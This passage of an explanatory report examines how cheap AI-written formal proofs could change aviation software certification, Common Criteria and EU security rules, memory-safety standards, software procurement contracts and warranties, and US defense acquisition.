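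An additional requirement that no single faulty sensor may cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly would have exposed the flaw, because an attempt to prove it would have failed at once. But an engineer would have had to think of that requirement, and the safety assessment gave little reason to, because it assumed pilots could handle the failure. A proof about code could not have tested that assumption. Boeing's redesign changed the requirements so that MCAS compares both sensors, switches off if they disagree, and acts only once for each event.

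The MAX was an extreme case of a common problem. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2010 that most software development errors were by then generally attributed to requirements, because source code errors had become less of a problem. If AI makes proofs cheap, the remaining errors will be even more concentrated in requirements and safety assessments. A supplier that saves money on unit tests would benefit from spending some of it on those two areas.

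Boeing certified the MAX as a change to a design that the FAA first approved in 1967. After the MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 ordering a review of that practice. The committee studying the question is still deciding whether new rules are necessary, according to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2026).

### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have published a lot about AI in the past two years, most of it on AI that runs in aircraft or helps operate them, such as a system that advises pilots. Very little covers AI that writes ordinary code that people then certify in the usual way.

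EASA proposed its first AI rules, which cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its latest concept paper on AI, which extends the agency's guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no human present.

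The main standard in preparation, ED-324, has a similar focus. It gives guidelines for aircraft systems that contain machine learning, and SAE International, an engineering standards body, will publish it as ARP6983. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. By June 2026, the planned date was the end of the year, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026) from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

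RTCA, which publishes DO-178C, has moved more slowly on AI. In its *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (March 2026), AI appears only in a list of topics for coming workshops. RTCA's joint forum with EUROCAE answers developers' questions about DO-178C and its supplements. RTCA's *Forum for Aeronautical Software* lists 26 published papers on subjects such as compilers, agile methods and tool qualification, none with AI in its title.

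The FAA's interim policy *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (March 2025) applies only to the agency's own employees and contractors, and it had a cancellation date of March 2026. It does not specify what evidence a manufacturer should submit for AI-written code.

A supplier that wants to use AI-written proofs next year will have to rely on the 2011 versions of DO-333 and DO-330. Neither document requires a person to write the proof. The supplier would still be wise to agree on the approach with its certification office before starting, because the first project to qualify Lean or Rocq as a proof checker under these documents will probably spend more time explaining the method than applying it.

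## What could proofs change in security certification under Common Criteria?

Aviation rules let a supplier replace some tests with a proof. Common Criteria, the scheme for certifying IT security, requires formal models at its top levels, but even there it doesn't require proofs about the code. A certificate also covers only one version of a product, so customers who install a security fix can end up running an uncertified version. Cheap proofs could help with both problems.

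### From security target to certificate

The vendor first writes a security target, a document that lists the threats, the product's security functions and the conditions it assumes. For common types of product, such as firewalls, a government or industry group may already have written a protection profile, a template of requirements that the vendor can claim to meet. A licensed private laboratory then studies the vendor's documents, tests the product and tries to break into it. Finally, a national body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. In the United States this body is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency (NSA) runs.

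A certificate means only that the product met the claims in its own security target, as GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, pointed out in *Information Assurance* (2006). If the laboratory found a flaw in a feature, the vendor could remove that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. A narrow security target therefore has the same weakness as a narrow specification for a proof. Evaluations were still useful, and NIAP officials told GAO that the average one led to two or three fixes.

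### What the seven levels require

An evaluation assurance level (EAL) sets how thoroughly the laboratory examines the product. The levels in the current edition, Common Criteria (2022), are cumulative.

| Level | What the developer supplies about the design | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | A basic description of the functions | One using publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | A basic design | Basic |
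| EAL3 | A fuller account of the architecture | Basic |
| EAL4 | A modular design, with source code | Slightly above basic |
| EAL5 | A semiformal design | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A formal model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | A formal specification and formal high-level design | High |

A semiformal description uses a notation with fixed rules, such as a state diagram. A formal description is written in mathematics, so people can prove things about it.

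Suppose a smart card holds a payment application and a transport ticket. At EAL6 the developer might state formally that neither can read the other's data, and write a formal model of the card's access controls. According to ANSSI (2022), the French cybersecurity agency, the developer must then prove that the modelled controls enforce the rule. At EAL7 the developer must also prove that the formal specification and the high-level design agree.

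The proofs cover only the design. The developer has to show which code implements each part of it, but people check this mapping by reading. Suppose the card looks up tickets with the faulty list function. In the model, a request for ticket 0 returns "none", so the proof succeeds. But the code reads the memory cell before the list, which might hold payment data. An evaluator could easily overlook the missing check. Heiser, one of seL4's creators, gives this gap between design and code as the reason that Common Criteria still requires testing at EAL7.

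seL4's proofs continue through the C code to the compiled program, so the same bug in seL4 would have made a proof fail. Besides the start-up code and timing, their gaps include the use of several processor cores, as Heiser (2021), in *Formal Verification and seL4*, notes. The seL4 project's page on certification also accepts that the proofs help with only one of six classes of evidence. A developer would still need to supply user guides, test results and records of how it controls changes to the code.

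A vendor can already ask for credit for a code-level proof. The standard allows vendors to add their own requirements to an assurance level if they can justify the value of those requirements, so a vendor could claim EAL4 plus a machine-checked proof that the network code never misuses memory. The laboratory would then have to evaluate that claim, but there is no established method for doing so.

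### Regulators relaxed a rule because proofs were expensive

The 2022 edition of Common Criteria requires a formal model of all of a product's security functions at EAL6 and EAL7. ENISA's *Formal methods* (2025), a guidance note from the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes this as challenging for complex products because of the work needed to develop, prove and evaluate the model. The note therefore lets developers model only the parts that matter most.

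An earlier version of the same interpretation, the Joint Interpretation Library's *ADV_SPM.1 interpretation for [CC:2022] transition* (2024), sets the minimum that must be modeled for two kinds of product. A chip maker must model memory management and the loading of new code, if the chip has them. The maker of a Java Card platform, which runs small applications on a smart card, must model the barrier between applications. These two kinds of product account for almost all EAL6 and EAL7 certificates of the past 20 years.

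AI has removed much of the work of proving, so regulators could reasonably restore the full requirement sooner than they expected. But an evaluator would have to read a much larger formal model and decide whether it describes the product. ENISA counts evaluation among the burdens, and AI has reduced the work of evaluation much less than the work of proving.

### What an evaluation costs, and how long it takes

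*Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022), a survey, gives an average certification cost of $250,000, covering the vendor's staff time, outside help, laboratory fees and certification fees. UT Austin's undated lecture slides, *Common Criteria Evaluations*, give $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months for EAL2, and $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years for EAL4. The laboratory CCLab advertises a much faster service in *Common Criteria EAL4+ evaluation within 4 months*, but the four months may not include the vendor's preparation. In 2006, laboratories told GAO that vendors took about six months on average to write the documents before testing could start.

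If a no-crash proof of an average library costs up to $45,000, it would add at most 18% to the average certification cost of $250,000. A firm already paying for certification could afford that. The proof would save the firm money only if it reduced the laboratory's work, and no current rule requires the laboratory to do less.

### Why the high levels became rare

Above EAL4, a vendor usually has to design the product for certification from the start. Common Criteria describes EAL4 as the highest level that is likely to be economical for an existing product line. As a rule of thumb, EAL6 cost $1,000 per line of code, which was too expensive for most software.

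Smart cards are the main exception, because they are small and because banks and governments demand strong evidence. *Chain of trust* (2024) reports that smart cards account for 32% of all certificates but 72% of active certificates at EAL4 or above. Few operating systems have gone beyond EAL4. Heiser lists Green Hills' INTEGRITY-178B, at EAL6+ in 2008, and Prove & Run's ProvenCore, at EAL7 in 2019. Windows 2000 and Red Hat Linux reached EAL4 or just above, and Heiser notes that attackers regularly break into such systems.

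The NSA tried to use INTEGRITY-178B, which had been certified on fairly simple hardware, to keep virtual machines apart on ordinary desktop computers. In March 2010 the agency concluded that it could not validate the system on those computers because their hardware was too complex. It withdrew its support for the protection profile involved and stopped certifying products at EAL5 and above. AI-written proofs would not have solved this problem, because a proof about an operating system needs an accurate model of the hardware, and desktop hardware has become more complex since then.

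The American scheme then dropped levels in favor of protection profiles. A level sets how thoroughly a laboratory examines a product, but two firewalls at EAL4 could have very different security targets, so buyers could not tell from the level alone which was safer. Heiser also says that the scheme paid too much attention to the development process and too little to the product, and that laboratories, which compete for vendors' business, rarely lose their licences. An American profile fixes the requirements and the evidence for one type of technology. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains that American profiles do not allow a choice of assurance level, whereas European profiles do.

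This makes American certificates easier to compare but leaves little room for proofs. Many profiles require exact conformance, which prohibits an evaluation from going beyond the profile. A vendor with a proof of its firewall's code would get the same certificate as a competitor without one. Proofs will count in the American scheme only if the people who write the profiles ask for them or accept them in place of a listed test.

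### An update can outrun its certificate

Suppose a company gets version 4.0 of a firewall certified, then finds a buffer overflow and releases version 4.1. A customer required to use certified products must choose between a version with a known vulnerability and one without a certificate. In GAO's 2006 survey, 10 of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products complained that the listed versions were not the most current. Vendors could have the new version evaluated from scratch or have only the changes validated, but both took time.

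The delay matters more as releases become more frequent. If the firewall's maker releases a version every five weeks and each review takes eight, each certificate arrives three weeks after the next version is released, so the latest version is never certified. If the review took two weeks, the latest version would be certified for three weeks out of every five.

When a product changes but its specification doesn't, cheap proofs could shorten the review. The maker proves the theorem again for the new version. The laboratory reruns the checker, confirms that the specification and assumptions have not changed, and matches the proof to the exact file that customers will install. Nobody has to argue that the update left the proved functions intact, so the laboratory can spend its time on what the proof doesn't cover, such as a new login page.

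Under the European scheme's 2024 rules, a minor change to a certified product already needs only an update to the certificate's records, while a major one needs a new evaluation of the affected parts. If a vendor has had its patching procedure certified in advance, it can release a fix for a critical vulnerability immediately, while the laboratory evaluates it.

Much depends on which changes count as major. In 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would count a change as major only if it harms security. Eurosmart, which represents the smart-card industry, wanted to include any change that significantly affects assurance. Under the Commission's definition, a successful new proof would be good evidence that a change was minor. Under Eurosmart's definition, a maker that rewrote all its network code would probably need a new evaluation even if the theorem still held.

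### What re-proving would leave in place

| Part of certification | What a cheap proof would change |
|---|---|
| Showing that an update preserves a proved property | It could replace most of the argument |
| Testing the product's other functions | Little |
| Penetration testing | It would rule out some attacks in advance, but the laboratory would still have to try the rest |
| User guides, delivery procedures and change records | Nothing |
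| Review by the national body | The reviewer could rerun the checker, but would have to understand the theorem |
| Recognition by other countries | Nothing, unless governments change their agreements |

Smart cards show why certification would still need penetration testing. An attacker may hold the card, cut its power at a chosen moment or measure how much current it draws, and a software proof usually assumes that the hardware works normally. A proof can also miss cryptographic weaknesses. In 2017 researchers showed that an attacker could work out private keys generated by a software library in Infineon security chips, some of which were certified at EAL5+. Estonia suspended the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. A proof that the library always produced two primes and a matching key pair would have been valid but would have missed the flaw, which was that the library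 picked its secret primes from too narrow a set.

*sec-certs* (2023) describes how hard it is to work out which certified products such a discovery affects, because the records are unstructured and don't make clear which products share components. Proof files could help because they identify the exact program. A regulator could search them for every product that relied on a theorem or processor model later found to be wrong.

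Even an unchanged product needs checking again, because attackers improve. Eurosmart (2025) describes re-assessment as testing whether the product's existing controls are still strong enough against a new threat. Rerunning an old proof does not test this, since the proof will succeed as before.

Expert reviewers may become the next bottleneck. In 2005 NIAP lost about ten of the people who reviewed laboratories' work, and training a replacement took one to two years. If cheap proofs led hundreds of firms to seek credit for formal evidence, few laboratories or national bodies would have enough people able to judge a specification.

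A Japanese official can rerun a proof from France and get the same result, but whether Japan accepts the French certificate depends on an agreement between governments. Since 2014, the main international arrangement has generally covered only evidence up to EAL2 or evaluations against jointly written protection profiles. A vendor that earned EAL7 with the help of AI would therefore get little credit for it in many export markets.

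### The European certification scheme

The EU has replaced its members' national Common Criteria schemes with a single one, EUCC, whose certificates are valid in every member state. Certification bodies have been able to issue them since February 2025. The scheme has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which ENISA says correspond to grades of the laboratory's vulnerability analysis. A product that resists stronger attackers gets the higher level. A formal proof cannot by itself raise a product from "substantial" to "high", though it may help the product resist the attacks.

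EUCC is voluntary, and the law it rests on, the Cybersecurity Act, may change. On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed a replacement in *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), which went to the European Parliament's industry committee. The Parliament's researchers found a strong case for reform but several gaps in the Commission's analysis, according to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*.

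The business lobby BusinessEurope has asked for certification to stay voluntary and to count as sufficient evidence of compliance, with no further national demands. Its position paper *Cybersecurity Act II* (2026) lists the costs of certification as changes to products and organisations, documents, tools, auditable evidence and outside assessment. A proof would mostly reduce the cost of evidence.

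### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is binding law and covers far more products than EUCC does. It applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. It exempts medical devices, cars and aircraft, which have their own rules, so it does not cover the infusion pump, but it does cover a hospital's firewall.

A maker must assess the risks and design the product to address them. The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, and must be secure in its default configuration. The maker must also list the product's software components, exercise due diligence over those from third parties, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that is normally at least five years.

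These duties apply from 11 December 2027. The duty to report began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also covers products already on the market. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Having a proof does not exempt a maker from any of these requirements.

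The Act sorts products by how much harm a weakness in them could do.

| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Photo editors, most games | The maker |
| Important, class I | Password managers, routers, home security cameras | The maker, if it fully applies recognised standards or holds a suitable certificate; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, hypervisors | An outside body, or a suitable EU certificate |
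| Critical | Smart cards, smart-meter gateways | As class II, unless the Commission makes an EU certificate compulsory |

Many outside bodies will probably be laboratories that already do Common Criteria work. A comparison that k-candidate (2025) summarises on a personal blog found that the requirements for outside bodies and for Common Criteria laboratories were closely aligned.

Under the Act, a security fix that doesn't change the product's purpose or add risk normally needs no new assessment, so re-proving the software after an update would save less than under Common Criteria. A proof would mainly be useful in the maker's technical file. For example, a camera maker that uses a free library for reading images could include a proof that the library cannot crash as part of its due diligence. If the proof attempt fails and reveals an input that lets an attacker in, the maker knows of an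 exploitable vulnerability, and the Act forbids it to put the camera on sale until it has fixed the vulnerability.

### Could a harmonised standard accept a proof?

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has recognised as a way to meet a law. A product that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies for about 40 standards to support the Act.

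The Act sets goals, such as protecting data from tampering, and leaves the methods open, so a standard could accept a machine-checked proof as evidence. It might require that code reading network data cannot misuse memory, and let makers show this with a memory-safe language, special hardware or a proof. Makers of class I products would have a considerable incentive to follow the whole standard, because they could then assess their own products. For a camera maker, a proof might be the cheapest way to do this while keeping its old C code.

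The harnesses for open-source libraries showed that a theorem can hold because it leaves out how real programs call the code. The standard would therefore have to state which calls and inputs a proof must cover, which processor models are acceptable, and which assumptions the maker must test. An official checking cameras in shops would need the proof files and a way to confirm that the camera runs the proved program.

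### The proposal to standardize memory safety

Much of this vocabulary does not exist yet, even for memory safety, the simplest property. *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* (Watson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) proposes to create it. The 22 contributors, from Cambridge, Google, Microsoft, Arm and several other institutions, report that memory errors have made up about two thirds of critical vulnerabilities in major systems software for more than two decades. They argue that vendors have little reason to eliminate these errors because others bear most of the losses. Buyers also have no common way to ask for memory safety or to check that they got it.

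The proposal's central distinction is between weak and strong protection. Weak methods make an attack harder but still possible. For example, placing a program's data at random addresses forces an attacker to guess them. Strong methods reliably prevent or contain a broad set of attacks. The four listed in the proposal are memory-safe languages such as Rust, formal verification, hardware that checks every memory access (such as the Cambridge-designed CHERI), and isolation of a program's parts so that a successful attack on one does not reach the others.

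Watson and colleagues want a technology-neutral memory-safety standard with several tiers of assurance and separate guidance for new and existing systems. A buyer could then ask for "strong memory safety" and accept a bid based on either Rust or CHERI. They expect the standard to be useful in purchasing, insurance, liability law and safe harbors, and in Common Criteria requirements that laboratories could test. One of their example policies would require strict memory safety in the firmware of every certified smart card, so that an attacker could not use a memory error to extract its keys.

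When they wrote, they considered formal verification the most reliable method but also one with very substantial development costs. They noted that better automation could spread it beyond a narrow set of critical uses, and the proofs of 2026 suggest that this has begun. They cite an estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines of code, or $1,000 a line, while the AI-assisted proof of xv6 cost about $19 a line. This comparison overstates the advantage of proof, because xv6 is tiny and AI has also made rewriting cheaper. But a firm that could not justify rewriting its old C code may now be able to prove parts of it safe without changing them.

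For new code, a memory-safe language will usually be the better choice. Watson and colleagues report that memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of Android's reported vulnerabilities after its developers moved most new code to such languages. Rust programs still contain some "unsafe" sections, where the programmer turns off part of the compiler's checking, and today people mostly review these by hand. A sensible top tier might require proofs for those sections alone, which would take far less work than proving the whole program.

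## What should a buyer of software ask for when proofs are cheap?

Most software has no security certificate, so a buyer has to rely on a demonstration, the seller's reputation and the contract. The buyer can learn little from these about bugs that appear only on rare inputs. Cheap proofs provide much better evidence, but only if the buyer asks for the right theorem. Buyers also need a contract that settles who pays for failures the theorem doesn't cover.

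### Why good software may earn no premium

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to explain what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. The security researcher Ross Anderson applied the argument to software in 2001.

Suppose half the firms that offer a hospital a scheduling system write it carefully and half don't. The careful version is worth $100,000 to the hospital and costs $75,000 to make. The careless one is worth $30,000 and costs $20,000. If the hospital cannot tell them apart, it will pay at most the average value, $65,000. The careful firms would lose at least $10,000 on each sale, so they leave the market. Once the hospital realises that only careless versions remain, it will pay at most $30,000. Nobody makes the careful version, although the hospital values it at $25,000 more than it costs.

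Real markets are less bleak, because customers talk to one another and firms want repeat business. But customers notice slow screens and frequent crashes much sooner than security holes.

A proof could bring the careful firms back. If it costs $15,000, a careful firm spends $90,000 in total and can charge up to $100,000. Most signals of quality stop working when they become cheap, because bad sellers can afford them too. A proof of a fixed theorem keeps working, because however little proofs cost, a careless firm cannot get one without fixing its code, and then it is selling good software. The hospital can also check the proof for little money by rerunning the checker.

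This advantage disappears if the hospital cannot judge the theorem. A careless firm could spend $2,000 proving something trivial, advertise its system as "formally verified" and charge $100,000 for software that cost it $22,000. Once hospitals realized this, they would again pay only $65,000 for a "verified" system, and the careful firms would leave. Cheap proofs make this easier, because the weakest theorems cost the least to prove. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026), from a firm that sells such audits, warns that the risk of overstated benefits grows as more people use formal methods.

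Few hospitals employ anyone who can read a formal specification. The rest could share the cost of an expert or use a specification that a trade body has already reviewed.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea of delivering a program with its proof dates from the 1990s. In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the person who receives the code sets the rules it must follow. Necula was thinking of cases such as an operating system that has to run a stranger's code inside its own memory.

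The receiver first publishes a safety policy that lists what the code may do, such as which memory it may read, and what must be true when it starts and finishes. A simple program then combines the code and the policy into one long logical statement. If that statement is true, the code obeys the policy. The producer proves the statement and sends the proof with the code.

The receiver works out the statement to be proved from the code that arrived, rather than accepting the producer's copy, and checks the proof against it. If someone has altered the code on the way, the old proof will almost always fail. In the rare case where it still passes, the altered code obeys the policy too. The receiver therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the code. A digital signature identifies the author but cannot show that the author made no mistakes.

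One of Necula's examples was a hand-written machine-code function that adds up the whole numbers in a list. The policy required it to respect the layout of the receiver's memory and to return a whole number. It did not require the number to be the correct total, so a function that always returned 0 would also have passed. That was enough to protect the receiver's memory, but a buyer who needs correct totals has to write a more demanding policy.

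Necula treated finding the proof as a harder problem than checking it, and AI has now made finding it cheap.

### What a delivery should contain

If the maker of the infusion pump buys the list function from a supplier, the supplier should deliver more than the program and a certificate.

| Item | Why the buyer needs it | For the pump |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | It defines what the supplier has proved | Return dose n if n is between 1 and the length of the list, otherwise "none", and never read outside the list |
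| The proof | The buyer can check it without trusting the supplier | Files that the pump maker can run on its own computer |
| The checker's name and version | Another version might have a bug or reject the proof | One release of Lean, and a second checker by different authors |
| The trusted assumptions | The theorem may not hold if one is false | The stated length is correct, and the chip behaves like the model |
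| A link to the exact program file | The proof may concern a different version | A fingerprint of the file in the pump |
| A duty to re-prove | An update can break the proved property | A new proof with each update |

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one character in the file changes the hash, so the pump maker can compare the installed file's hash with the one in the proof documents. If the proof concerns source code, the supplier also has to show that compiling preserved the proven property. Least Authority notes that compiling can involve several steps, each of which adds an assumption, and that most of the tools used are unverified.

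Leo de Moura, interviewed in Lorica's *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), says that two of Lean's independent checkers are verified and a third is on its way. A buyer can therefore require that proofs pass a checker the supplier did not choose.

The list of assumptions takes more work. Lean can report which axioms a proof uses, but it cannot detect that the model of the chip is too simple. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) describes several recent breaches in which the code worked as intended. In one, KelpDAO lost $292 million after attackers compromised a single outside verifier and got it to sign a forged message. The firm, which sells formal verification, argues that people rarely write such assumptions down and that writing a specification forces them to. This slightly overstates the benefit, because a specification can also leave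 out an assumption.

Buyers already ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a product. In July, CISA replaced the 2021 federal guidance on what an SBOM should contain (Smith, *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*, 2026). A supplier could add the theorems proved about each component to the SBOM.

### An acceptance clause

An acceptance clause sets out when the buyer has to take the software and pay for it. In plain words, the pump maker's might read:

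> The buyer will accept the software when it meets four conditions. Both checkers in Schedule B accept the proof of the theorem in Schedule A, on the buyer's own computer. The proof relies only on assumptions listed in Schedule C. The fingerprint of the delivered file matches the one in the proof. The software passes the tests in Schedule D on a real pump. Acceptance does not end any claim about a fault that these checks could not reveal.

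The supplier could meet the first condition by changing a definition. For example, if Schedule A refers to a "valid list", the supplier could redefine that term so that only empty lists are valid. The contract should therefore fix the definitions as well as the theorem, and the buyer should use a tool such as Lean's Comparator to confirm that neither has changed.

A large proof may also take too long to check, so the clause should set a time limit on a named type of computer.

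The last sentence matters because acceptance has legal effects. Under the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the model law on sales that nearly every American state has adopted, a buyer who accepts goods can no longer simply reject them. The buyer can still claim damages if it reports the fault in time, but a badly written clause could let the supplier argue that a successful proof ruled out any such claim.

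### A warranty tied to the theorem

A warranty covers what happens after acceptance:

> For five years, the delivered file will behave as Schedule A requires on the pump in Schedule B. If it does not, the supplier will repair it, prove the repaired version, and pay the buyer's losses up to $2 million, whether or not the supplier was careless. The supplier bears the loss if an assumption in Part 1 of Schedule C is false, and the buyer bears it if an assumption in Part 2 is false.

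Without the last two sentences, the promise would be nearly worthless. If the proof is valid, the software cannot violate the theorem while every assumption holds, so a supplier that promised good behavior only "under the stated assumptions" would almost never have to pay. The contract should assign each assumption to whoever can check it most easily. The supplier chose the model of the chip and the checkers, so those belong in Part 1. The pump maker writes the code that calls the function, so it should be responsible for the stated length of the list.

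The clauses would deal with the five ways a proved pump can still give the wrong dose as follows.

| Fault | Would the acceptance clause catch it? | Who pays under the warranty? |
|---|---|---|
| The specification numbers doses from 1, but the pump numbers hours from 0 | Only if the tests include midnight | The pump maker, which approved the specification |
| The theorem's conditions contradict each other, so the proof is vacuous | Only if someone tests the theorem on faulty code | The pump maker, because the theorem requires nothing |
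| The chip stores doses in 8 bits, but the model does not | Only if the tests include a large dose | The supplier |
| An unproved motor driver delivers each dose twice | Only if the tests measure the drug delivered | The pump maker, unless another contract covers the driver |
| A bug in one checker lets a false proof through | Probably, because the second checker should reject it | The supplier |

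The pump maker can protect itself against a vacuous theorem by also having the supplier promise that it tried and failed to prove the same theorem for versions of the software with known bugs.

If attackers are already exploiting a security hole, the pump maker will want the fix before the new proof is ready. The contract could let the supplier deliver an emergency fix at once and the proof within 14 days. A small supplier may be unable to pay $2 million, so the pump maker might require it to carry insurance.

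### What present contracts allow

Under most software licences, the seller provides the software "as is" and limits its liability to what the customer paid, often over the past year.

Courts usually enforce limits on damages in software licences between businesses. In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), a construction company had used Timberline's software to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug, but Washington's Supreme Court upheld the licence, which limited damages to the price of the software.

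The buyer should put the theorem in the contract. American courts often apply the Uniform Commercial Code to software, and under it "as is" normally removes the implied promise that a product is fit for ordinary use. An explicit promise is much harder to remove. If the contract describes a program as "proved never to read outside its memory", a general disclaimer will not normally cancel that description. A promise on a web page or in a sales meeting is weaker, because many contracts provide that only the signed document counts.

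*Chatlos v. National Cash Register*, the case in which a court refused to recognise computer malpractice, shows what an explicit promise can be worth. Chatlos agreed to pay about $46,000 for a computer system that never did most of what the seller had promised. In 1982 a federal appeals court upheld damages of about $202,000, the difference between the value of the promised system and the $6,000 value of the delivered one. But the same court had earlier enforced a clause that barred Chatlos from recovering the business losses the failure caused. A pump maker that wants compensation for a recall therefore has to negotiate a term that covers it, like the one in the draft warranty.

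The law also limits what a seller can exclude. Many American states will not enforce a liability cap in cases of gross negligence, which helps explain why Delta accuses CrowdStrike of it. The UCC treats a limit on damages for injuries from consumer goods as presumptively unfair. British law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury that its negligence causes.

### What American defense programs have learned

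The Pentagon buys a great deal of software and has funded much of the research on machine-checked proofs. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) concluded that formal methods had moved from research into practice. It recommended that the Pentagon strongly encourage their use for critical components, and that its research agency, DARPA, send "formal methods engineers" to a few programs to build such components.

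Procurement officials must be able to specify how much assurance each part of a project needs and to judge the evidence they receive. According to the National Academies, security assurance does not fit into a system's specification because it is not something the software does. Buyers have therefore required documents and tests. A theorem partly solves this problem, since "the program never reads outside its memory" can be written into a contract as precisely as a screen size.

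The strongest evidence that software with machine-checked proofs can withstand attack comes from DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program, described in *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). Professional attackers first took control of an ordinary small drone in flight. Researchers then rewrote its software and proved, among other things, that it was memory-safe and ignored any message without valid credentials. The attackers had the source code and six weeks, but could not break into the new version.

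In the next phase, the researchers put an unproved camera program on the drone and gave the attackers full control of it. The seL4 kernel isolated that program from the rest of the system. The attackers destroyed the camera program in mid-air but could not affect the flight. The buyer of a large system may therefore get most of the security benefit from proofs about the parts that keep the others isolated. The tests excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct.

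Fisher and colleagues hoped that military tenders would begin to require proofs, and that the winning firms would then use the same skills on insulin pumps and pacemakers. Progress has been slow. *Provable Security* (2026), a set of slides presented in May by Shull, a Pentagon official, still listed as barriers a lack of clear guidance, a shortage of experts and a belief that proofs cost too much. The slides respond to a Senate committee that had told the Pentagon to write a strategy for moving DARPA's work into production.

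Shull's draft sets out five levels of evidence that a contract could require. The lowest is an automatically extracted description of the system's architecture, and the second is a description of every valid input. The third is a certificate of memory safety, the fourth is proofs of stated properties, and the highest is a full functional specification with proofs of security against defined threats. A buyer could start at a low level and move up, which seems better than demanding full correctness from suppliers that have never written a specification.

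The costs should become clearer soon. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects with each of the armed services, lasting about 24 months, that will measure the security gained and the money, time and expertise needed. The Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper drone for the first project, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). Attackers test each system before and after the work, so the results should be more useful than most case studies. Shull reports that a 2025 Pentagon assessment of one purchase found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, but gives no figures.

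### The attestation rule and the Pentagon's fast track

The federal government's main attempt to raise the quality of the software it buys was to ask sellers about their methods. In 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to get signed statements from software producers that they followed secure development practices, and CISA later published a common form for these statements. A firm could sign truthfully and still deliver software with a buffer overflow, because the statement covered only how the firm worked.

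The Trump administration first dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), issued on 23 January 2026 by the budget office's director, Vought, then rescinded the rule itself, calling it "unproven and burdensome". Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and set their own assurance policies, and they may choose to use the old form or require an SBOM.

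This leaves each agency free to ask for proofs in its own contracts. A supplier may therefore face different demands from different agencies, which would be expensive if every agency wrote its own specification for the same product.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been working on faster software approval, and in April 2025 it announced the Software Fast Track. DevX, a technology news site, reported that an outside assessor would examine each company on 12 risk factors, and that the company and the assessor would each submit a software bill of materials (SBOM). The Pentagon planned to use AI to look for differences between the two SBOMs.

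More than 400 industry responses showed that the evidence requirements were unclear. According to MeriTalk, vendors did not know what counted as a valid attestation or how often they had to provide one. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* reports that assessing classified software is also a bottleneck, because assessors need independence, technical capacity and security clearances. Proofs would help with both problems for the properties they cover, because the Pentagon could name the theorem and the checker and run the checker itself.

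### An untrue claim of formal verification

A firm that sells "formally verified" software to the government takes on a legal risk that most sellers to private buyers do not face. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each claim. An insider can sue over the fraud on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

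Suppose an agency pays $2 million, in 20 instalments, for a firewall because the seller describes it as formally verified. The proof covers only one small parser, and the firewall is worth $1.5 million. The government has lost $500,000, so the seller could owe three times that, $1.5 million, plus at least $280,000 in penalties.

The government has to show that the claim mattered to its decision to pay and that the seller acted knowingly, which includes reckless disregard of the truth but not an honest mistake. A seller that let an AI model write both the theorem and the proof, and advertised the result without anyone reading the theorem, would be at some risk. The vagueness of "formally verified" may not protect the seller, because the Supreme Court held in *SuperValu* (2023) that what a company believed about its own claims matters even if the rule it allegedly broke was ambiguous.

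No court appears to have applied the Act to a machine-checked proof, but companies have settled cases under it over software security. Cisco agreed to pay $8.6 million in 2019 over video surveillance software with known security flaws. Illumina, which makes genetic sequencers, agreed to pay $9.8 million in 2025. The government argued that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. By the same reasoning, a vendor could have to pay for a false claim of proof even if the software never failed. The end of the attestation rule does not change this, because the Act also covers statements in contracts and bids.

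### Should governments buy only proved software?

A government could go further and require proofs for some or all of the software it buys. This would immediately create demand for proofs, and private buyers could use the resulting specifications, but it could be expensive.

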